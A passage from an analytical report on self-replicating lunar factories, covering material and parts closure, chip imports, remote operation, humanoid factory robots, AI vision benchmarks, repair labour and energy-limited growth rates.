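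The calculation makes it plausible that one robot could cast enough parts, but casting may not be able to make every kind of part needed. The appendix's list of common machine parts includes bolts, shafts, gaskets and hoses, and a flexible gasket would be hard to make by any of the four processes. The list contains no ball bearings, lenses or cameras, although the workshop's main finishing tool is a laser.

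Plaster also creates a new supply problem, because it sets only with water, which boils away in a vacuum. The robot therefore has to work in a chamber filled with nitrogen, and needs 483 kilograms of water to set 2.6 tonnes of plaster. The factory would have to recover nearly all of this water each time it broke up the moulds.

### How closure reached 100 per cent

Earlier studies of space manufacturing put expected closure at 90 to 96 per cent. According to Freitas and Merkle, the NASA team aimed for 100 per cent in materials, parts and energy, but allowed some instructions to come from Earth. The team came closest to showing full closure for materials.

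*LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, another appendix, explains the method. The team listed the substances in the factory, added the chemicals needed to produce them, then the chemicals needed to produce those, and continued until they found no new ones. Solar cells and chips, for example, need traces of boron. Extracting it takes sulphuric acid, recovering the sulphur takes calcium chloride, and purifying the boron takes chlorine, so the team added all three to the list. They couldn't work out the extraction in detail because nobody knew enough about which lunar minerals contain boron.

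The finished list has 12 minerals, 11 further process chemicals and 18 elements: iron, aluminium, magnesium, titanium, manganese, chromium, carbon, silicon, calcium, oxygen, phosphorus, boron, fluorine, hydrogen, nitrogen, sodium, chlorine and sulphur. There is no copper, so the motors would need aluminium windings.

The team then calculated closure from the extraction ratios. If element n makes up a share Oₙ of the factory and requires a ratio Rₙ, a plant that works at a ratio R supplies

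Cₙ = Oₙ if R is at least Rₙ, and

Cₙ = Oₙ × R / Rₙ if R is smaller.

Closure is the sum of Cₙ over all the elements. Suppose copper makes up 2 per cent of a factory and requires a soil-to-machinery ratio of 2,150, while everything else requires less than 10. If the plant processes 10 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery, its closure is 0.98 + 0.02 × 10 / 2,150, or just over 98 per cent. NASA's 18-element factory reaches 100 per cent at a ratio of 45.

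This figure was based on a rough recipe and, more importantly, the calculation covers elements rather than parts. A heap of pure iron, aluminium and silicon in the right proportions would also have 100 per cent closure. The report's test for parts is whether the factory can make every kind, enough of each, and fast enough, but the team had no parts list with which to calculate this. Freitas and Zachary thought it might be cheaper in practice to import the last 5 to 10 per cent.

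### Later designs

The summer study's report also covers a design by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980). Their factory builds three complete copies of itself, rather than spreading outward from a seed, and then switches to making products, so one factory becomes 40 after three generations. People can override its controls at any time. Freitas and Merkle say it might need power in the gigawatt range, hundreds of times the other design's 1.7 megawatts.

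In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt took up Freeman Dyson's idea of self-reproducing machines in a desert. Their machines, called auxons, are robots 10 to 30 centimetres long that run on electrified ceramic tracks. They scrape up topsoil, carry it to ovens, and build more tracks, robots and solar panels. Freitas and Merkle report that the colony would double every three to six months and use ten common elements. They also report that Lackner and Wendt did not specify what the machines are made of.

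That doubling time looks optimistic. At an average of 250 watts of sunlight per square metre, a 20 per cent efficient panel generates between 110 and 220 kilowatt-hours per square metre in three to six months. That is less than the energy needed to make a square metre of silicon panel on Earth, and the auxons would also have to make robots, ovens and tracks. They would need a kind of panel that takes much less energy to make.

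Other designers tried to shrink the seed. Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University proposed sending only two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels to the Moon, 5 to 10 tonnes in all. People on Earth would control the robots remotely to build a factory covering about a square kilometre. Freitas and Merkle report that by 2004 his group had built robots that assembled copies of themselves from ready-made subsystems, and had tested casting an actuator, the part that makes a robot move, from substitute materials.

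*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) starts with machines that cannot copy themselves. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and contains excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and three robots with hands. It makes a second generation out of poor alloys. These machines are cruder than the first set and weigh 2.5 times as much for the same work. Later generations improve until the sixth can make everything. If each generation takes two years, the build-up requires 12 to 41 tonnes from Earth. Sending 12 tonnes leads to 156 tonnes of machinery, and sending 41 tonnes leads to as much as 40,000.

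This approach replaces the heavy seed with a long period of outside help, during which operators on Earth control the early robots, and rockets keep bringing electronics. Shubov goes further, keeping a growing team of astronauts or remote operators in charge permanently and continuing to supply complicated parts from Earth.

In 2020 the engineers Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein also accepted incomplete closure when they proposed a space probe of under 100 kilograms that could make 70 per cent of its own mass and would carry microchips for its copies. A thousand such probes would still contain about 30 tonnes of parts from Earth. That is a useful saving over launching 100 tonnes of finished probes, but only about threefold.

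Ellery, by contrast, wants to avoid imports by designing the machine around materials the Moon can supply. The design in *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) starts from a list of these materials, sets out the chemistry to purify them, and uses 3D printing to make the machine's main components.

The table sets these designs side by side. A dash marks a figure that published summaries of the design leave out.

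| Design | Seed mass | Power source | Closure | Doubling time | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's growing factory, 1980 | 100 t, assumed | sunlight, 1.7 MW, rough estimate | 100% of materials, calculated; parts argued | 2 calendar years, assumed | optional supervision |
| von Tiesenhausen and Darbro | – | sunlight, gigawatt range | full, argued | – | can override |
| Lackner and Wendt's auxons, 1995 | – | sunlight | not calculated | 3–6 months, estimated | very little |
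| Chirikjian, 2004 | 5–10 t, estimated | sunlight | near full, intended | – | build the factory remotely |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12–41 t over several deliveries, modelled | sunlight | rises to 100%, target | 2 years per generation, assumed | remote control, then supervision |
| Shubov | left open | sunlight or nuclear | almost all parts, intended | under 1 year, desired | in charge throughout |
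| Borgue and Hein, 2020 | under 100 kg | – | 70%, estimated | – | supply the chips |
| Ellery | 20 t, assumed | 2 MW; solar, later nuclear | near full, intended | about 4 months, assumed | – |

None of these numbers comes from a working factory, and even the modelled ones depend on assumptions about machines that don't exist yet. For example, Metzger and colleagues assumed that each printer would make 0.5 kg of parts an hour, while the commercial printers they looked at made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At those slower speeds, a generation could take as long as ten years.

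Printing everything would be a mistake in any case, because printers are slow. A 300-kilogram printer working at 0.1 kilograms an hour takes 125 days to produce its own mass. Shubov cites a 25-tonne machine that produces its own mass in steel pipe in two days. Metzger and colleagues suggest using the printers to make moulds and casting most of the parts, which would make their factory similar to NASA's workshop.

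### Why chips are the hardest parts

Lists of parts that a lunar factory might import usually include ball bearings, precision instruments and electronics. Bearings need very round balls and hard steel, but machine shops have made them for well over a century. Computer chips are far harder to make because they require purer materials, more steps and greater precision.

Silicon for chips can contain only about one foreign atom in a billion. Blue Origin's solar-cell silicon may contain 10,000 times as much impurity. NASA's designers mentioned zone refining, in which a heater moves along a silicon rod and the narrow molten band carries impurities to one end. They admitted they had not investigated such processes thoroughly.

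The manufacturer then cuts the silicon into thin wafers and builds the circuit in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch away part of the surface, and add other materials. An advanced chip can take around a thousand steps. If one failure ruins the chip, 37 per cent of chips work when each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, but only about one in 23,000 works when each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

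The most advanced machines for projecting the patterns, made by the Dutch company ASML, weigh around 180 tonnes each, nearly twice as much as NASA's entire seed. Each has more than 100,000 parts. A chip plant also needs furnaces, etching machines, measuring instruments and very clean rooms.

NASA's team estimated, based on a personal communication, that its chip plant would have a mass of 7 tonnes and need 20 kilowatts. The summary table in the main report lists 3 tonnes, in brackets, and its lowest figure for the whole parts workshop is 137 kilograms, which is too low to include a chip plant of either mass. The chips of 1980 were much simpler than today's, and a lunar factory could use simple ones. The Moon's natural vacuum would also help, since several steps of chip-making require one. But the team gave no design for the plant, so no one can check whether 7 tonnes would be enough or whether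 the factory could make the plant's own tools.

### Importing them

Shipping chips seems the obvious answer because they are so light. The NASA team estimated that the seed's computers would need 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes) to store a description of the factory and about 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) to run it. A memory card weighing less than a gram can now hold both.

But the import bill grows with the factories. If a seed of mass m doubles n times and a share f of all new machinery comes from Earth, total imports are

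M = f × m × (2ⁿ − 1).

A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year for 20 years grows to about 105 million tonnes of machinery. If 1 per cent of that has to come from Earth, the imports total about 1.05 million tonnes. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram near the lunar poles requires launching about four kilograms into low orbit, so rockets would have to lift 4.2 million tonnes. According to Shubov, the world launched 16,200 tonnes of payload between 1990 and 2010. At Shubov's 2020 price of 1,400 dollars per kilogram to low orbit, the launches would cost 5.9 trillion dollars.

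The next table shows how much a smaller share helps. It assumes yearly doubling and, generously, that rockets could land 10,000 tonnes of cargo on the Moon every year.

| Share from Earth | Imports per 100-tonne copy | Total after 20 years | Imports exceed 10,000 tonnes a year in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 tonnes | 10.5 million tonnes | year 11 |
| 1% | 1 tonne | 1.05 million tonnes | year 15 |
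| 0.1% | 100 kg | 105,000 tonnes | year 18 |
| 0.001% | 1 kg | 1,050 tonnes | year 25 |

Making the imported share a thousand times smaller allows only ten more doublings, but these make the final mass about a thousand times larger. A factory that needed one kilogram of bare chips per copy could grow to 105 million tonnes on a thousand tonnes of imports, which is a large but believable shipping programme.

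Getting down to one kilogram would be difficult because robots need more than bare chips. Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes, of which about 390 kilograms, or 5 per cent, is electronics. Most of that is probably boards, wiring, cases and other parts that are much easier to make than chips. A factory that made those parts itself would greatly reduce its imports without making any chips.

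### Building chip plants later

Metzger and colleagues plan to do this in stages. Their machines first make crude resistors and capacitors, then circuit boards and cases, while the chips still come from Earth. The fourth generation builds dust-free laboratories and the first lithography machines, the tools that project the patterns. The lithography machines contain imported chips, but the fifth generation can use them to make its own. The lunar chips would have fewer transistors than those from Earth, and later generations would improve them. The share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90 per cent in the third generation to 95, 99 and finally 100.

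A single chip plant could supply the whole Moon. Metzger and colleagues therefore avoid the word "self-replicator", since industries, like ecosystems, do not copy themselves as complete sets. Their lunar industry as a whole would still count as a replicator once it could make everything it needs.

The problem is much easier if many factories share one chip plant. Suppose a 100-tonne seed factory doubles in mass every year and imports one kilogram of chips for each copy. After ten years the factories weigh 102,400 tonnes and have imported about one tonne of chips in total. If a complete chip industry weighed 10,000 tonnes, it would be 100 times as heavy as the seed, but only about a tenth of the total mass after ten years. Importing chips first and making them later is therefore more convincing than packing a chip plant into the seed.

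Metzger and colleagues chose the percentages for each generation as targets, and their model doesn't list the machines or chemicals that would achieve them, so it doesn't show that the plan would work on schedule. They expect that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. If the targets slip, they say, the industry can grow more slowly to keep the imports affordable. That would lengthen the doubling time.

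### Tubes and relays

A factory could also do without chips. Chirikjian proposed controlling the lunar robots with relays (switches moved by electromagnets) and vacuum tubes (devices that control a current of electrons between metal plates). Both are bulky, but their parts are large enough for a simple workshop to make. A tube on the Moon might not need a glass bulb, because it would already be in a vacuum.

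Chirikjian's group tested the idea of a circuit that helps to copy itself. A conveyor belt carried a code past a reader, one line at a time. The control circuit turned each line into one of seven robot movements, and the robot picked up components and placed them to form another circuit. The components were toy building blocks with factory-made transistors inside, so the test covered assembly but not making electronics from raw materials.

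Tubes also need scarce materials. Their heaters are usually tungsten, which isn't among NASA's 18 elements. Mare soil contains only 0.36 grams of tungsten per tonne, so one kilogram would take at least 2,800 tonnes of soil.

The bigger difficulty is computing power. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes and used 150 kilowatts to perform 5,000 additions a second. It weighed about 27 tonnes, more than a quarter of the mass of NASA's seed. Storing the 16 billion bits the seed needs to operate would take 32 billion tubes, at two per bit. Even at one gram each, they would weigh 32,000 tonnes. Magnetic memory made from lunar iron could replace most of those tubes, but it wouldn't make the processor faster.

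Tubes and relays might therefore be good enough to switch a furnace or control a motor, but they could not run software that recognises objects, plans repairs and coordinates hundreds of robots. A factory that relied on tubes would need people, or computers with imported chips, to make most of the decisions.

### The missing parts list

No one has published a complete list of parts and manufacturing processes for any of these factories. This is a serious objection because one missing item can stop the copying. A factory that can make everything except the seals for its chemical plant will stop when the seals run out, even if they account for only a thousandth of its mass.

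NASA's designers knew this. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* acknowledges that a rigorous proof would have to list every screw, washer and spring, with the number needed and a way to make each one from raw metal in time. The designers thought this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for the simplest systems. The whole summer study, including teams working on other subjects, took about 10,000 hours.

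They offered a general argument from von Tiesenhausen and Darbro instead of a list. If engineers took apart every machine in existence, they would find a finite number of kinds of parts, many of them shafts, wires and motors that differ only in size. Making them takes a finite number of operations, fewer than the number of parts, because one operation can make several. A finite number of machines can therefore make all the parts, including their own, and human industry proves that such a set of machines exists.

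The argument is correct, but a finite set can still be very large. *Feasibility* contains a better way to think about its size. Suppose a design begins with P kinds of parts, and that making each kind requires, on average, r new kinds of parts in additional machines. Those parts need machines too, and so on. If r stays constant and is less than 1, the total is

P × (1 + r + r² + …) = P / (1 − r).

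NASA's designers guessed that the seed might have about 1,000 kinds of parts. The full list would then have 2,000 kinds if r is 0.5, 10,000 if r is 0.9, and 100,000 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list grows without end unless the additional machines start to use parts already on it. No one has measured r for a lunar factory, and according to the report, the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

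The designers planned to keep r low by using few kinds of parts, simple shapes and no more precision than necessary. Where a gap remained, engineers would add a machine, check whether it created new gaps, and repeat. This method is reasonable and worked for the list of chemicals, but it has hardly been applied to parts. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, for example, returns to materials and sets dust aside because it is a problem for all lunar machinery.

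Estimates of the remaining work differ enormously, but they cover different tasks. One estimate is tens of thousands of hours to produce a list, which would occupy ten people for a few years. Shubov thinks that designing the machines that shape and assemble the parts could take hundreds of thousands of years of expert work, including experiments. His estimate is closer to what a builder would need, because a list is much less than a tested design.

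Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro wanted to find the gaps by experiment. In the first phase of their programme, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts and load its program into the copy. The copy would then have to build another, which they called the fertility test. In the second phase, the robot would also assemble other useful products. In the third, it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make the parts and the machines that make them. In the last, it would start from rock and soil. No one has yet run the fertility test on Columbia University's budding robots, and the RepRap printers do not reach the third phase because they make only some of their own parts.

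## Running a factory without people

Even with a complete list of the parts it has to make, a lunar factory would need a way to deal with faults such as cracking plaster moulds. On Earth, people handle such problems even in highly automated plants. If the conveyor that feeds a furnace stops, the cause may be a jammed rock, a seized bearing or a faulty sensor. A technician finds it by looking, listening and feeling which parts are hot. If the repair needs a bracket and there is no spare, the technician cuts a temporary one from scrap. Meanwhile, an operator keeps the melt in the furnace from solidifying, and a planner finds other work for the machines further down the line. If an unusually sticky batch of ore caused the stoppage, somebody also has to change how the plant handles it.

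Replanning is probably the easiest of these jobs to automate, because scheduling software already does it well when it has accurate information about the plant. Diagnosis and repair are harder because faults rarely repeat exactly. A factory that makes its own parts could avoid some improvised repairs by replacing whole motors or pumps, much as a Columbia robot dropped a dead bar and picked up a new one. But a robot would still have to reach the broken pump, undo bolts that dust or heat may have jammed, and reseal the pipes.

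### Control from Earth

People on Earth could do some of this work by radio. A command has to travel the distance D to the machine, and the picture showing its result has to travel back, both at the speed of light c. The shortest possible delay is therefore

t = 2D / c.

A radio signal takes 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon, 384,000 kilometres away, and back. Asteroids in the main belt are between about 1.1 and 4.3 times as far from Earth as the Sun is, so the round trip takes roughly 20 to 70 minutes. Relay satellites and data processing add to both delays.

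In experiments at MIT in the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan found that people controlling a robot arm with a delay tend to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make the next one. If a repair takes N movements, each lasting a seconds, and a signal takes t seconds to travel there and back, the repair takes N × (a + t) seconds. A repair with 200 two-second movements would take 7 minutes with no delay. Controlled from Earth, it would take 15 minutes on the Moon and three to ten days in the asteroid belt. Soviet operators coped with the lunar delay in 1973, when they drove the Lunokhod 2 rover 39 kilometres across the Moon.

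| Task | On the Moon | In the asteroid belt |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a drill that jams | local software | local software |
| Steering a digger or a robot arm | people on Earth, slowly | local software |
| Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault | people on Earth | people on Earth, if the plant can safely wait |
| Changing the schedule or a part's design | people on Earth | people on Earth |

Remote control, like imported parts, has the drawback that the need for it grows with the factories. If a seed has 100 robots and each needs a person's help 1 per cent of the time, one operator on duty is enough. After 20 doublings there are 105 million robots, which need about a million operators on duty and, with 40-hour weeks, more than four million on the payroll. Half of them would have to start work during the last doubling. For the original staff to be enough, the share of time each robot needs help would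 have to halve with every doubling.

### Driverless mines and lights-out factories

The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless trucks for years in the Pilbara, an iron-mining region of Western Australia. Controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, supervise the trucks, and driverless trains take the ore to the coast. These machines haul rock day and night with little help, but people at the mines still maintain the equipment and generally operate the excavators that load the trucks.

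A "lights-out" factory is automated enough to run in the dark. The best-known example belongs to Fanuc, a Japanese company that uses its own industrial robots to make more of them. According to widely quoted figures from the early 2000s, its plant near Mount Fuji built about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Robots have therefore been helping to build robots for decades by machining and assembling many of the parts, but other companies supply materials and electronics, and people maintain the plant.

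Thirty days without people is impressive for a factory on Earth, but NASA's lunar seed was designed to take a working year to make one copy. Fanuc's robots also work in a building that people put up, on parts that arrive in known positions. The seed would have to level its own ground, lay cables and connect new machines while the old ones kept running.

### Humanoid robots on production lines

A robot with hands and legs could in principle do many different jobs, so a seed would need fewer kinds of machine. Car makers are now testing humanoids. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, from the robot company Figure, describes an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, the company's humanoid, placed sheet-metal parts in a welding fixture, to within 5 millimetres, on 10-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. It ran for more than 1,250 hours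 and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

Each cycle involved three parts and was supposed to take 84 seconds. But 30,000 cycles in 1,250 hours averages 150 seconds each, so the robot either missed the required pace or spent much of its running time waiting. Figure's targets were more than 99 per cent correct placement and no human interventions per shift, but it published neither result. The robot's forearm failed most often.

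BMW has moved on to the next model, Figure 03. *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, from Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, describes it sorting parts for the assembly line. Ulrich Wieland, BMW's head of logistics at the plant, admitted that the humanoids are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

Chinese manufacturers have published more results. The figures below are their own, as reported in TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) and People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

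| Robot | Job | Result | People at the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | loading nuts in a car plant | 98% success | about 99% |
| Xiaomi | sorting console panels | 90% success | – |
| Aitu | separating pieces of one type of fabric | 97% success | – |
| PIABOT G2 | tasks in an electronics plant | 2,283 in eight hours, no errors | – |
| PIABOT G2 | cutting screw threads in seat-belt parts | as little as 12.9 seconds each | about 18 seconds |

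Some of these robots already match people at one job, or nearly do, and they are improving quickly. The success rate of Xiaomi's robot rose from 90.2 to 98 per cent in four months, so its failure rate fell almost fivefold. PIABOT's G2 made no errors in a shift of 2,283 tasks, but its true error rate could still be as high as 0.13 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. At the same pace, that would mean nine errors a day.

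The robots' main weakness is unfamiliar work. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, told Xinhua that humanoids can do individual processes well but cannot "run an entire production flow without human involvement". A robot that has learned to handle one fabric may fail with another. Dust and reflections also disrupt the robots' vision, and the Moon is dusty and very harshly lit.

Athletic ability doesn't help robots much with factory work. In August 2026, humanoids beat human records in the 100 metres, 1,500 metres and high jump (Gasgoo, *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling*, 2026). The same month, a Reuters investigation, *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), described a training centre in Liuzhou with more than 100 robots. About a dozen people in headsets guide some of them through tasks such as sorting crates and packaging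 noodles. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement in about 50 attempts, and a novice gets one in 300.

Tesla has the largest ambitions. By August it was building several hundred of its Optimus humanoids a week, according to reporting by The Information cited in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Most went into testing and data collection. The few that work in Tesla's factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. People still build the robots, and Tesla moved workers from its car lines to do it.

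On an earnings call in October, Elon Musk, who runs both Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, said Tesla would start delivering its Optimus robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the robot's AI, hands and durability all need more work first. The fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to produce training data.

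A lunar factory might not need humanoids. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that they can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs. General Motors is testing robots that have arms and hands but no legs. Engineers who designed a factory for robots from the start could also put every bolt within reach and make every part easy to grip. This argument is strong for routine production but weaker for repairs, since a broken machine no longer has the shape or position that its designers planned.

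### Good at mathematics, less reliable at seeing

The AI running such a factory would be very strong in some respects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) begins with AI's gold-medal performance at the world finals in competitive programming and with AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Software this capable could presumably write control programs and reschedule production with little difficulty.

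Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 much simpler questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The average for the same five models was 85.8 per cent.

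If a model with 97 per cent accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The actual result is better because the mistakes cluster in particular questions. In a factory, engineers can find a recurring weakness by testing for it. But a robot that mistakes a cracked seal for a sound one may well do so again on a second look, and every robot with the same software would share the weakness.

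Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. But 58 per cent of the questions included an image, so the imbalance is smaller than it sounds. Individual human testers answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is less than the best models scored on the full set. The test also included only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. It therefore shows that vision is a relative weakness of AI, but not that people see more reliably overall.

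A second benchmark, *HumanSightBench* (2026), had similar results. The models tested had consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 visual questions, which are easy for people and range from reading text to tracking objects. Both benchmarks use prepared questions, whereas a robot in a factory can move its camera, touch the part or measure it, and also has to act on its answer.

Inspection matters because small errors add up in a machine with many parts. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). If robots assembled it with 98 per cent success at each part, they would make about 200 mistakes per robot. Finding and correcting 99 per cent of those mistakes would still leave an average of about two hidden faults in each robot, and these robots would build the next generation.

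### How much labour goes to repair

Suppose a factory has n machines, each machine breaks down every m days on average, and a repair takes one robot h hours. There are n/m breakdowns a day, which need n × h/m hours of work. If the factory has one robot for every k machines, and the robots work around the clock, they supply 24 × n/k hours of labour a day. The share that goes to repair is

f = k × h / (24 × m).

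The number of machines cancels out, so a large factory spends the same share of its labour on repairs as a small one. The figures in the table are for a factory with one robot for every 20 machines.

| Length of repair | Breakdown every 7 days | Every 30 days | Every 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 24% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 8 hours | 95% | 22% | 2% |
| 24 hours | 286% | 67% | 7% |

If robot labour limits growth, repairs multiply the doubling time by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of robot labour that repairs require. With breakdowns every 30 days and 8-hour repairs, a doubling time of one year becomes 15 months. With 24-hour repairs, it becomes three years. If f exceeds 100 per cent, machines break faster than the robots can fix them, and the factory eventually stops.

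Failed repairs increase the labour needed. If a repair attempt works with probability s, the robots need 1/s attempts on average, so f has to be divided by s. A factory that spends 67 per cent of its labour on repairs could not survive if half its attempts failed, because repairs would then need 133 per cent of its labour.

Thirty days is a realistic figure to worry about, since one of Musk's goals for Optimus is that it not wear out after a month of use. Complex machines break down often even when their parts last a long time. If each of Optimus's 10,000 parts lasted 100 years on average, failed at random and stopped the robot when it failed, the robot would break down every 3.7 days on average. Running for 300 days between breakdowns would require parts that last more than 8,000 years on average. Real robots do better than this because many parts, such as covers and brackets, rarely fail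 or don't matter much when they do.

Rapid growth would help a little. In a factory that doubles every year, half the machines are less than a year old, so a smaller share are worn out than in a factory of constant size, but a larger share would have assembly defects that show up in the first weeks. The model also leaves out the labour of making spare parts, and it assumes that breakdowns are spread evenly, though machines of the same age that have worked in the same dust could easily fail together.

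### Plans for factories on the Moon

SpaceX has the most ambitious plan of any company. Musk told investors on 4 August 2026 that Starship, the company's large reusable rocket, would land heavy cargo on the Moon, where robots would help build factories (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*). The factories would make AI satellites, and an electromagnetic launcher would throw them into space. Musk conceded that this sounds like "super sci-fi" but insisted it would happen. He gave no details of the robot workforce, though Wall presumes it would be Optimus robots.

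Musk said that lunar industry could grow to 1,000 times the economy of Earth, perhaps a million times, "in terms of intelligence launched to space". That measure has no obvious unit, so the claim is hard to check. The parts he mentioned making on the Moon are solar panels and radiators, which are heavy and fairly simple. If the chips came from Earth, importing them would make sense for the same reason it does for a replicator. But a factory that makes satellites doesn't have to copy itself, and the plan doesn't depend on full closure.

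Separately, Musk said in February that Optimus would be the first von Neumann machine, another name for a replicator. In June, when the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase asked whether SpaceX should build a self-replicating spacecraft, Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first one, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). Robots and solar panels would provide the labour and power, but they would still need a mine, a refinery, workshops and a source of chips, which are most of the problem.

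In *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026), Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, considered manufacturing on the Moon a reasonable idea, mainly because launching from there takes less fuel. Leaving the Moon does take less than a twentieth as much energy per kilogram as leaving Earth. But fuel is a small part of the cost of a launch from Earth today, and most of the money goes on building and operating the rocket. Suermann's argument is about why a lunar factory would be useful, not whether robots could run one.

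Lou expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving that robots can handle individual processes, and to start using them across several coordinated tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030. If he is right, robots will only be starting to run whole production lines on Earth by the end of the decade. AI is advancing quickly enough that he could be too cautious about the software, but progress in software will not make the robots' fingers and gears last longer.

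Government plans are smaller and more definite. NASA intends to complete a permanent lunar base with a nuclear reactor by 2032. In 2022 it gave the Texas company ICON a $57 million contract, running until 2028, to develop ways of building landing pads and roads from regolith. China sent bricks of simulated lunar soil to its space station in 2024 to see how they withstand exposure to space. As of 2025, it planned to launch the Chang'e-8 lander in 2029 to test the use of lunar materials on the Moon.

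| Project | What exists or has funding | What is still an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Optimus | early production; supervised factory work | general-purpose work, self-copying |
| Starship | test flights, one of which released 20 satellites | regular heavy cargo to the Moon |
| SpaceX lunar factories | public statements | robot-built factories and a launcher |
| NASA lunar construction | development contract | permanent base by 2032 |
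| Chang'e-8 | scheduled mission | larger structures made from lunar soil |

SpaceX could pay for some early experiments itself, but in the quarter it reported in August, its space division lost $542 million and its AI division lost $1.26 billion. The NASA and Chinese projects will test bricks, roads and landing pads, which have no moving parts. No project in the table has a scheduled test of robots building or repairing another robot on the Moon.

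## Growth rates compared with the human economy

Most of the doubling times in the published factory designs are assumptions. One can check them against the factory's power supply, because a factory cannot build machines faster than its power supply can deliver the energy needed to make them.

### Growth when energy is the limit

Suppose a replicator has a mass of M kilograms and delivers p watts of useful power per kilogram. "Useful" means the power that goes into making more machinery, after computing, lighting and repairs have taken their share. If a kilogram of new machinery has an embodied energy of e joules, the replicator adds pM/e kilograms every second. If its machines last for a time L on average, it also loses M/L. The net change is

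dM/dt = (p/e − 1/L) × M,

so the mass grows exponentially at the rate

r = p/e − 1/L

and doubles in a time of ln 2 / r, where ln 2 is 0.693.

If a factory has 5 watts of power per kilogram, an embodied energy of 200 megajoules per kilogram, and machines that last ten years, each kilogram delivers 158 megajoules a year. That is enough to make 0.79 kilograms of new machinery, while wear removes 0.1 kilograms. The growth rate is therefore 0.69 per year, so the factory doubles in almost exactly one year. The table changes one input at a time.

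| Change | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 | 1 year |
| 1 watt per kilogram | 0.06 | 12 years |
| 20 watts per kilogram | 3.1 | 2.7 months |
| 1,000 megajoules per kilogram | 0.06 | 12 years |
| 50 megajoules per kilogram | 3.1 | 2.7 months |
| machines last 30 years | 0.76 | 11 months |
| machines last 2 years | 0.29 | 2.4 years |
| machines last 1 year | −0.21 | never; the factory shrinks |

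The growth rate depends on embodied energy and power only through their ratio, e/p. This ratio is the energy payback time of the whole factory, about 15 months in the example. If the machines wear out sooner than that, the factory shrinks.

None of the inputs comes from a working lunar factory, but an experiment partly supports the figure for embodied energy. NASA's Kennedy reactor used 104 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen. At that rate, extracting a kilogram of iron from its oxide takes about 107 megajoules, and a kilogram of aluminium takes 333. So 200 megajoules per kilogram is a reasonable guess for a machine made mostly of metal, although shaping the parts and making electronics would add to it.

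Data from machines on Earth give some support for this lifetime. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), a calculation of how fast an automated American economy could grow, uses official statistics in which equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year. That corresponds to a lifetime of five to ten years, although part of the loss comes from obsolescence rather than wear. Nobody knows how long the same equipment would last in lunar dust.

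The power per kilogram is a guess. NASA's seed has 1.7 megawatts for 100 tonnes, which averages 8.5 watts per kilogram if it runs only during the day. With the other two inputs unchanged, the formula gives a doubling time of under seven months, but NASA's designers assumed two years. Either much of the power would be used for something other than making machinery, or casting and assembly would take longer than supplying the energy. The formula therefore gives a maximum growth rate, and a real factory could grow much more slowly.

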